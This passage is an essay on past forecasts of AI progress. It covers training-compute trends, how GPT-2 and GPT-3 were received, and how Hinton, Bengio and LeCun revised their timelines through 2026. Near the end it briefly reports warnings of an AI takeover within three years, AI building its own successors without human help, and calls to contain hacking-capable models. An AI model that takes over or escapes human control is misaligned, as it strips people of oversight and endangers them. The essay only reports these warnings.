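This supplied much of what Garfinkel had asked for, including a threshold, an estimate of its uncertainty, and a date for reaching it. It also made the assumptions explicit, so anyone who disagreed could change a number and see the effect on the forecast. In a 2021 critique, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method. He argued that machines would not use computation as brains do, so the amount a brain uses was no guide to what AGI would need, and that one new idea could make the anchors irrelevant. Moravec had already tried this method in the 1980s, when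 he expected computers powerful enough for human-level AI by about 2010. In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040.

### What happened to the trend

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only twice as much compute. The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero and compares it with later systems. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4.

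| System | Operations if the trend had continued | Operations used |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 9 × 10^32 by December | Under 10^26 |

Brockman's five-year forecast ran to June 2023, when the largest known training run was several thousand times smaller than he had expected. Training compute doubled about every eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4.

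Later studies with more systems also found slower growth. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Amodei and Hernandez seem to have counted correctly, but their sample was small and ended with two exceptionally large runs, and growth slowed after 2017.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a graph of how well the company's models predict text at the end of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took under 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the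 compute used for Claude, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

The claim covers only "most" models, so some may be larger. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, noted that the figure includes training after pretraining. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov, who tracks model sizes closely, thought Anthropic's biggest models probably exceeded it. He guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 operations for one that the company had delayed until January 2027. That would still be nearly 600,000 times less than the old trend implies.

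Carey was therefore right that the trend could not last, and it ended well before anyone reached his spending limits. Budgets still grew enormously. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends Carey's $20 billion in about six months, but not on a single training run. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (reprinted in Willison 2025).

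The rest goes to other experiments, other models and customers. In 2018 OpenAI thought that most neural-network compute was used to run finished models, so companies had plenty of chips they could move to training. By contrast, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, mostly for research and development, with less than a third for serving customers. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute.

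Garfinkel was right that growth in training compute would slow, but the disappointing progress he expected to follow never came. He had adopted OpenAI's assumption that compute was one of the main drivers of progress. Progress held up partly because algorithms improved much faster than people expected. Kaplan and McCandlish both credit better algorithms with a large share of recent gains, and Nesov guesses that improvements introduced in 2026 alone cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three years.

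Kaplan's data also show how much can change after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well at the end of pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. (The companies measure pretraining on different data, so only comparisons within a company mean much.)

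Grok 4's training compute came close to Carey's median figure for the childhood milestone in 2025, four years after the trend would have passed it, but the model was not equivalent to an 18-year-old. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a fifth of that amount. They write software and prove theorems that hardly any 18-year-old could, but lack some of an 18-year-old's ordinary learning ability. Carey had made the comparison conditional on an equally efficient algorithm, which nobody has. His figure turned out to be in roughly the right range for AI that does valuable intellectual work, but this was partly luck, since estimates of the brain's computing power span more than eleven orders of magnitude.

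Brockman's broader claim seems to have held up better than his compute forecast. He told Congress that neural networks in 2018 had a lot of room to improve with scale and modest changes in method, and they did improve, using far less compute than he expected. McCandlish now warns against relying on compute to judge what a model can do. Anthropic used to support a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations, but since June it has recommended 10^25 because the higher threshold could miss some very capable models.

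## How GPT-2 was received in 2019, and the mood before GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT, trained on 7,000 books, was the language model that Greg Brockman described to Congress in June 2018. On 14 February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, which had much the same design but more than ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on more than ten times as much text. GPT-2 wrote more fluent prose than any earlier program, and it could do several tasks that nobody had trained it to do, though it did some of them badly. It could not reliably give the total when one trophy was added to two. Both optimists and sceptics about deep learning took GPT-2 as support for their views.

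### What GPT-2 learned by predicting words

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, they followed links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up.

The model's only training task was to predict the next word. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, gives the example "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble", after which a good model should give "starting" a high probability and "frisbee" a low one. The training procedure compares each guess with the real next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

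P(passage) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

The same model can therefore write, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and judge which of two sentences is more probable.

Radford and colleagues thought this might teach a model other tasks too, because web pages contain many examples of them. A page might quote a French remark and then translate it, and a model that knows some French will predict the translation better. They tested the idea without training the model further, an approach known as *zero-shot*. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, as internet users do before summarizing a long text.

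| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the missing common noun in a children's story | 93.3% | Previous best 85.7%, people 96% |
| Predict the last word of a long passage | 63.2% | Previous best 59.2%, people over 95% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | Previous best 63.7%, people over 92% |
| Answer questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 55 | People 89 |
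| Summarise news articles (overlap with a human summary) | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| Translate French into English (standard translation score) | 11.5 | Best system trained without translated examples 33.5 |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | Systems that search documents 30 to 50% |

GPT-2 did best on tasks close to predicting words. Its summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random, and its translations into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a dictionary. Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able". Its French still surprised them, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier researchers had used.

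OpenAI also trained three smaller versions of GPT-2, and scores generally rose with size. On predicting the last word of a passage, the four models scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest. The smallest got no more than 1% of the factual questions right, and the largest got about five times as many right. In its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it expected more compute and data to improve performance further. The last-word scores gave some reason to doubt this, because each doubling in size added about six percentage points between the two smallest models but only about three between the two largest.

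OpenAI at first released only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Journalists wrote headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Without access to the full model, most people spent much of 2019 judging GPT-2 by a weaker version or by samples OpenAI had picked by hand. OpenAI admitted that a good sample usually took several tries. It released the full model in November, after two students at Brown University had published their own copy.

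### Skills that nobody had trained

In his February 2019 essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", Scott Alexander argued that the model had learned to translate and summarise, without anyone setting out to teach it, because these skills helped it predict text. A better predictor might learn more skills. Alexander was also drawn to a neuroscience theory that the brain works largely by predicting what it will sense next. If that is right, training a network to predict is closer to copying the brain than it looks.

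The summarising test gives Alexander some support. When Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:", the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so the model had learned something about what the phrase means, even though it summarised badly. Alexander did not exaggerate GPT-2's ability. In another essay, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, he compared its writing to dreams and concluded that "a brain running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI of 2019. He gave no date for human-level AI, and a step towards it could come ten years or a hundred years beforehand.

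In a lecture in March 2019, Ilya Sutskever said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". The remark became well known through *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a New Yorker article about machines that write. When Seabrook asked him about it, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally. He meant that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. He added that researchers could not rule out real understanding once networks were as large as the brain.

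The pseudonymous essayist Gwern later explained the reasoning in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), measuring a model's uncertainty about each character of text in bits. An untrained model starts at 8 bits per character. It gets to about 5 by learning which letters are common, and to 3 or 4 by learning which words exist. Its sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, still well above the human level of about 0.7.

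The remaining errors add few bits to the loss but are hard to learn to avoid. A model that can't predict whether Janelle is "he" or "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that can. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds even less. To remove these last errors, a model would have to keep track of people, objects and causes, because nothing simpler predicts the right words.

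Gwern had never found this argument convincing before GPT-3, although he saw no flaw in its logic. A perfect predictor might need more text than exists, or a network too large to build. It might also memorise facts without ever learning to reason. Sutskever's claim was about an ideal machine, so it could be true without helping anyone predict what the next model would do.

Sutskever had claimed that perfect prediction requires understanding. Gary Marcus objected that people understand sentences they did not predict, and that Shakespeare's audience could follow a sonnet that surprised them. This is true, but it shows only that someone can understand without predicting perfectly, which does not contradict Sutskever's claim.

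### Readers who weren't concentrating

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, was more interested in what GPT-2 showed about its readers. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), she wrote that OpenAI's samples looked entirely normal when she skimmed them, but that she noticed contradictions when she read them carefully. A news story named unicorns after their distinctive horn and then described them as having four horns. In a fantasy passage, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look for mistakes.

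She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". She drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that a lot of human talk is "babbling", in which people string together words that usually co-occur, without any deeper model of the subject. He thought most of his students wrote their essays this way.

Seabrook tried something similar with experts. The psychologist Steven Pinker had dismissed GPT-2's output as "superficially plausible gobbledygook", so Seabrook gave part of Pinker's explanation to a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained further on old New Yorker articles. He then asked people where Pinker's words ended and GPT-2's began. Nearly everyone got it wrong, including Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director. Only David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, answered correctly.

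If people often write without reasoning, as Constantin argued, GPT-2 may have written fluently without reasoning either. She thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition, but generally not yet deliberate reasoning. Her observation also suggests that machines may have been closer to doing some human jobs than some people expected, because a program doesn't need to be able to concentrate to do work that people do on autopilot.

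### Trophies, cookies and lions

Marcus tested GPT-2 with questions a small child could answer. He published the results early in 2020 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He gave the model the start of a sentence and let it continue:

- Two trophies on a table plus another made "five trophies".
- Four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies, with more as a topping and a filling.
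- Someone who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English and someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish.
- If everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield, it followed that Peter had only just learned that Susan was a ghost.

Marcus had begun posting such failures in October 2019. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the network had not been trained on numbers, so Marcus added questions about animals, places and causes. GPT-2 got most of those wrong too. It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented that December, but he did not give people's scores on the same questions.

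Marcus called GPT-2's prose a major advance and praised its ability to stay on a topic, but he thought it didn't understand what it wrote. It would end a phrase about somebody's language with the name of a language, but often the wrong one. Since developers had given this approach every advantage in data and computing power, he concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". His 2018 critique of deep learning had called for hybrids with rule-based systems, and Ferrucci told Seabrook that he was betting on them too.

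The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell came to a similar view by examining one of GPT-2's best results, its score on Winograd schemas. A reader of "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" has to know which animal hunts the other to tell what "they" refers to. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had found that many of these sentences contain clues to the answer. "Lions" appears near "predators" in ordinary text more often than "zebras" does, so a model can choose correctly without knowing anything about hunting. On a new set of schemas without such clues, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

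Mitchell thought GPT-2 had no model of the world. Speech recognition had become accurate without any understanding, and she considered whether conversation might too, if researchers added more layers and better data. "I would bet against this," she wrote. Unlike many of the sceptics, she had identified a result that would prove her wrong.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had read Marcus's books as a teenager, thought Marcus was missing the point. Around 2001, programs had struggled even to form the English past tense. GPT-2 could write long, grammatical sentences in many styles and, with some extra training, imitate Vladimir Nabokov well. Marcus had argued in 2001 that a network could manipulate symbols without appearing to. Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 had this ability in some form or good writing did not require it, and that the second possibility should have astonished linguists.

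This is a good argument about language, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over timelines. A machine that writes like Nabokov but miscounts four cookies as 24 is scientifically remarkable, though it would do poorly at a job. Forecasters mainly needed to know whether a larger model would make the same mistakes.

### What later models did with the same questions

GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given a few examples. On the Winograd schemas without giveaways, where GPT-2 had scored about as well as chance, GPT-3 got 70% with no examples and 78% with some. GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023, and people score about 94%. Today's leading models answer the trophy and cookie questions easily.

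Participants in a 2019 LessWrong discussion, *Implications of GPT-2*, had argued about the same kind of failure. One was "pretty sure" GPT-2 could not finish a sentence that sorted the list 3, 1, 2, 2. He then became less sure, because ordinary text probably contains "2, 3" more often than "3, 2", and proposed finding the median of five numbers instead. He expected GPT-2 to get that wrong at least a fifth of the time. After GPT-3 came out, another participant pointed to its arithmetic and accused him of moving the goalposts. He denied it. His forecast had been only about GPT-2, so GPT-3's performance could not refute it. Few people had written down the broader forecast that GPT-3 could refute, which was that models of this kind would never learn arithmetic.

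In 2022, Marcus and Alexander argued about how far later GPT models had fixed the errors of earlier ones. Alexander had predicted that developers would soon fix the flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and cited Marcus's lists of GPT errors as a precedent. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), he wrote that later versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of those errors. Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

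Alexander's forecast was more accurate than Marcus's. In 2020 Marcus had offered the failures as evidence that the approach was not working, but most of them disappeared without the change of approach he wanted. Later models, unlike GPT-3, could have learned the answers from his article, but that wouldn't help them with new questions of the same type. Marcus's diagnosis is harder to judge, because a model that answers correctly 99% of the time could understand the question or have a very good substitute for understanding. He was right that models would remain unreliable, and they still are on harder tasks.

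Alexander also won a bet that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw several complicated scenes that DALL-E could not, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth.

In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, an essay from the same period, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 appeared clever but asked whether such models were good models of human language. They could do a person's work even if they failed completely as a theory of the mind.

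### The turn of 2020

Many researchers expected a slowdown. In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told Wired that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year and that the field would soon hit a wall. He said an experiment might already cost millions of dollars, but nobody could afford hundreds of millions. In January 2020 BBC News asked whether the field was about to enter another AI winter, close to the kind of story Rodney Brooks had predicted for 2020. Some researchers it interviewed described a plateau, and Marcus said that current techniques could take the field only so far.

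Pesenti's forecast is the easiest of these to check. Like Ryan Carey in 2018, he extrapolated a real trend, but only Carey allowed for budgets in the billions. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, had cost more than $100 million.

Meanwhile, companies were building much larger language models. Google had one with 11 billion parameters by October 2019, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced one with 17 billion, about eleven times the size of GPT-2. None of these models required extraordinary amounts of compute. Seabrook reported that processing GPT-2's training text had taken almost one petaflop/s-day, less than a thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero had used, so there was room to train language models with much more compute.

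In the same month as the BBC article, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve. The prediction error fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its data or its compute. For the models in the GPT-3 paper a few months later, the relationship was roughly

error ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, and so reduces it by about 10%.

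This kind of evidence was missing when Ben Garfinkel questioned OpenAI's compute trend in 2018. It showed that more compute reliably improved prediction, at least over the range Kaplan's team had tested, but not what a given improvement would let a model do. Someone could easily have thought a 10% reduction for ten times the money was a bad deal.

There is little sign that GPT-2 changed anyone's date for human-level AI. Soon after the announcement, a LessWrong reader asked *How does OpenAI's language model affect our AI timeline*. One commenter argued that GPT-2 relied on simpler tricks than real reasoning, so it was little guide to the next year. But if someone found one new trick for reasoning, progress might be very fast with the large amounts of compute then available, so the commenter moved some probability to earlier dates. The commenter did not give the size of the shift or the original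 dates.

The surveys show no shift either. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers more than six months after the announcement, and the median date was almost the same as in 2016. In May 2019 Brooks moved his date later because of self-driving cars. OpenAI's staff gave much earlier dates in their vote, but there was no previous vote to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether GPT-2 affected their answers.

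### Gwern on what people had missed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern looked back at why most people, including himself, had not foreseen its abilities. The large models of the previous year had led him to think that returns were starting to diminish and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Instead, text prediction kept improving at the forecast rate. Gwern wrote that he knew of no one who had predicted in numbers that the new abilities would appear where they did.

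The *scaling hypothesis* of the title is the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks and learning methods applied at a large enough scale. Gwern thought that Sutskever, Amodei and a few others at OpenAI believed it and that most of the field did not. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers would work out the brain's abilities one at a time and then scale up each one. He expected this approach to take DeepMind another decade or two.

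Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's prediction error, from 3.3 to 1.73, but this overstates the improvement. The 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units as the 1.73, GPT-2's error is about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. The jump in what GPT-3 could do is therefore more surprising, because a smaller improvement in prediction produced it.

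Gwern was harshest about the experts. He wrote that they had no coherent model of how AI progresses and would have made the same reassuring statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He asked anyone still certain that AGI was far off whether they had made a written prediction of GPT-3's abilities. This was a fair challenge to Marcus and Pesenti, who had expected current methods to reach their limits, but less fair to the surveyed researchers, who had forecast dates for dozens of specific tasks.

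Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and five months after its release he noted that nobody had built anything close to its size. He was right about the technology but underestimated how quickly its critics' employers would copy it. Within three years, Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were competing to train larger models.

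## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun expected, and what they said later

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which they had continued through years when most AI researchers ignored the method. Before 2020, all three thought human-level AI was a long way off. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio said they expected it decades sooner than they had before. LeCun still says that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

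### Hinton's two forecasts of 2015

On 21 May 2015, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* reported that Hinton, who then worked at Google, expected computers to have common sense within a decade. He was due to speak at the Royal Society in London the next day. At a Royal Society meeting that year, probably the same one, Khatchadourian heard Hinton tell Nick Bostrom that he expected AI to be achieved "no sooner than 2070."

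Hinton's hopes for common sense rested on what he called thought vectors. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, which works like a position in a space of meanings. Training moves the words around until the positions reflect how people use them, and arithmetic on them starts to make sense:

Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

Hinton wanted to represent whole sentences as lists of numbers. A translation network could turn an English sentence into one such list and then turn the list into French. If the numbers captured the thought and not just the wording, a program might learn which thoughts follow from which, a kind of reasoning.

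The two forecasts are compatible. Common sense is only part of human intelligence, and "within a decade" is the newspaper's paraphrase; the words it quotes from Hinton include no deadline. But the forecasts imply a gap of about 45 years between a machine that reasons and is good company and one that matches a person, which Hinton did not explain. He could see a path from Google's existing software to common sense. He may have seen no such path to human-level AI, and given 2070 mostly to convey that.

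The nearer forecast has held up well. By 2025 people were talking to language models for fun as well as information, as he had predicted, and the models could answer most everyday common-sense questions. He was only partly right about the method. Representing a long sentence as a single list of numbers loses detail, and in 2014 Bengio and two colleagues had already published a remedy called attention, which lets a network use every word of the original sentence as it translates. The transformer, and so nearly every later language model, depends on attention.

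Hinton could also be too optimistic. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has since admitted that he was wrong by about a factor of three, which would make the five years fifteen. He remained cautious about general intelligence. In an interview for a 2016 award from the BBVA Foundation, he said that machines would probably get smarter than people at almost everything, "but it'll take a long time".

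Hinton had doubts about backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a neural network, which he had helped to make popular in the 1980s. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it, because the brain did not seem to learn that way, and that researchers might need to throw it away and start again. Anyone who thought so would naturally expect human-level AI to take a long time.

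### Why Hinton changed his date in 2023

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Language models had surprised Hinton. He had long treated explaining why a joke is funny as a test of understanding, and in 2022 Google's PaLM model could do it. GPT-4 also contained far more knowledge than any one person has, although he guessed that it had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a brain. He began to think that backpropagation, which he had suggested six years earlier that researchers abandon, might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

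The comparison is suggestive, but brains and language models face different problems. A person has an enormous number of connections and relatively little experience, while a language model has fewer connections and trains on far more text than anyone could read. Backpropagation may be better than the brain's way of learning at storing a lot of knowledge in a small network, but worse at learning from a handful of examples.

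Hinton's other reason came from his last project at Google, which was to find ways of running neural networks on cheap, low-power analogue hardware. Each analogue machine would be slightly different, so the numbers that one had learned would be useless to another. Digital copies of a network are identical. If n copies read different text, and each works out a change Δ to its numbers, every copy can apply the average:

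change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Copies of a model can share what they learn, so each copy benefits from what all the others have read. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. Copies of a model with a trillion parameters can exchange roughly a trillion bits at every step.

This is a good argument that digital systems will eventually know more than people, but it doesn't explain why Hinton changed the date. Google's engineers were already training copies of networks in parallel by 2012, so he could have made the same argument before he gave 2070 as the date. The new evidence in 2023 was how much the resulting models could do.

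Hinton's opinion about controlling such machines had hardly changed. He told Khatchadourian in 2015 that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, except for babies controlling their mothers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him making almost the same remark in Toronto in November 2026. When Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he did the research anyway, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". But he later changed how he spent his time because he had come to expect the danger within 20 years rather than after 2070.

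### Hinton in 2026

Hinton's estimates since 2015 have had different targets: AI being achieved, general-purpose AI, and machines smarter than people.

| When he said it | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| March 2023, describing his earlier view | 20 to 50 years | 2043 to 2073 |
| May 2023, describing his earlier view | 30 to 50 years or longer | 2053 to 2073 or later |
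| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| November 2026, describing what he had been saying | Perhaps within 10 years | By about 2036 |

He gave the two descriptions of his earlier view within weeks of each other, but their earliest estimates differ by ten years. He probably never had an exact date in mind.

In the early summer of 2026, according to PureSource News, he told a conference in New York that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and might reach Einstein's level within 20 years. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis about five months later, so his forecast for mathematics already looks cautious.

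His language became more urgent that autumn. *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, by the journalist Constantin (2026), quotes him as saying in October that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". He was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang was exaggerating, since the radiology forecast was wrong on timing but the one about common sense was roughly right. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a fair defence of his estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, but it works less well for "a couple of years", which sounds very much like a forecast.

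In November Hinton attended lectures by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) reports that Hinton had been telling people machines might overtake them within ten years, and that he found it frightening to hear Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. The article's headline has Hinton warning that AI will kill everyone in three years, but the three-year figure is Christiano's. According to Field, Christiano told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" in that time. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported a week later that Hinton now thinks AI is close to developing its own successors without human help.

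### Bengio and the missing abilities

Before 2020, Bengio talked about what AI lacked and declined to say when human-level AI would arrive. In a lecture at the field's largest conference in December 2019, he borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He said deep learning was good at System 1 but still needed System 2, including reasoning in steps, coping with situations unlike the training data, and understanding cause and effect.

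Bengio was working on causation himself. In a paper from January 2019, he and his colleagues trained two models on the same data about two quantities, A and B, where A causes B. One model learned how often each value of A occurs and how B depends on A. The other learned how often each value of B occurs and how A depends on B. Both fitted the data equally well. The researchers then changed how often the values of A occurred. The first model adapted from fewer examples because it had to relearn only those frequencies. The second had to relearn both parts, because a change in A alters both the frequency of B and the apparent dependence of A on B. Bengio hoped that a network could learn what causes what by comparing how quickly it adapted under each arrangement.

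The experiment shows why causal knowledge is useful when the world changes. It does not rule out models learning causal knowledge through training to predict text, and later models did learn some.

Bengio explained his change of mind in an August 2023 blog post. He had thought that human-level AI would take "decades to centuries", but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. When ChatGPT came out, he at first focused on its faults, as someone who had spent years on System 2 would. Over the following months he came to think that the gap to human-level AI might be much smaller than he had assumed, and that companies were racing to close it. He also admitted that wanting to feel good about his life's work had made it hard to take seriously the arguments that it was dangerous. Fortune has reported that he feels guilty about having helped to invent deep learning.

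This explanation is more useful than those most forecasters give, because it separates the evidence from his reasons for ignoring it. But he had published no date before 2020, so any estimate of how much his forecast changed relies on his memory of what he used to think.

In 2019 Bengio was mostly asking what AI still couldn't do, but he now spends much of his time on what could happen if it soon gains those abilities. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that the major dangers might be five to ten years away but that people should prepare in case they came sooner. By then he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In September 2026, Stan reported in *The window for action may close* that Bengio and Hinton had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could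 trigger an intelligence explosion. Two weeks later, according to Constantin, they and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was the most dismissive of the three about existing systems. In October 2017 he told The Verge that they were "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence. He thought the missing ability was learning by observation. Babies learn by watching that unsupported objects fall, without anyone labelling what they see.

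In a December 2016 lecture, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself was learning to predict the world from unlabelled data, which nobody yet knew how to do well. Learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each kind of learning provides. A reward gives a learner a few bits now and then, and a label gives somewhat more, but every second of video contains millions of bits to predict.

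He was right about the ingredient. GPT-2 and its successors learned by predicting unlabelled data, as he had recommended, but from text. LeCun does not think text is enough, and his strongest argument is again about quantity. A leading language model might train on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 450,000 years to read. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

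16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

By LeCun's arithmetic, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the model has from all that text. Shane Legg had expected AGI to follow once models could train on more than a lifetime's experience, which by this measure they have not yet done.

A good objection is that most visual input is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. People blind from birth also grow up intelligent, though they learn about the physical world through touch and sound. LeCun answers that repetition makes learning possible, because a system can predict only what has some regularity. The evidence from robots favours him. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas robots still can't fold laundry at human speed after years of work.

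He has a second argument, about errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of having made no error is 37% after 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. But this formula doesn't describe how current models work, because it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models trained to reason at length often notice a mistake and go back, and a proof checker such as Lean can catch what they miss. If the formula applied, nobody could have used such models to reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

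LeCun's most specific prediction was also wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023 language models were answering questions about this example correctly. He had underestimated how much people reveal about the physical world when they write about other things.

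He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company based in Paris, to build *world models*, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His design, which he set out in 2022, does not try to predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly don't matter. One network, the encoder, turns each part of the video into a summary, and another predicts the later summary from the earlier one. Training reduces

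distance between Pred(Enc(earlier part)) and Enc(later part)

The system can make its predictions perfect but useless by giving everything the same summary, and much of the research has gone into preventing this. In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could plan how to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in a new place, and succeeded 65 to 80% of the time. That is impressive after so little training on robot data, but still far short of being able to clear a dinner table.

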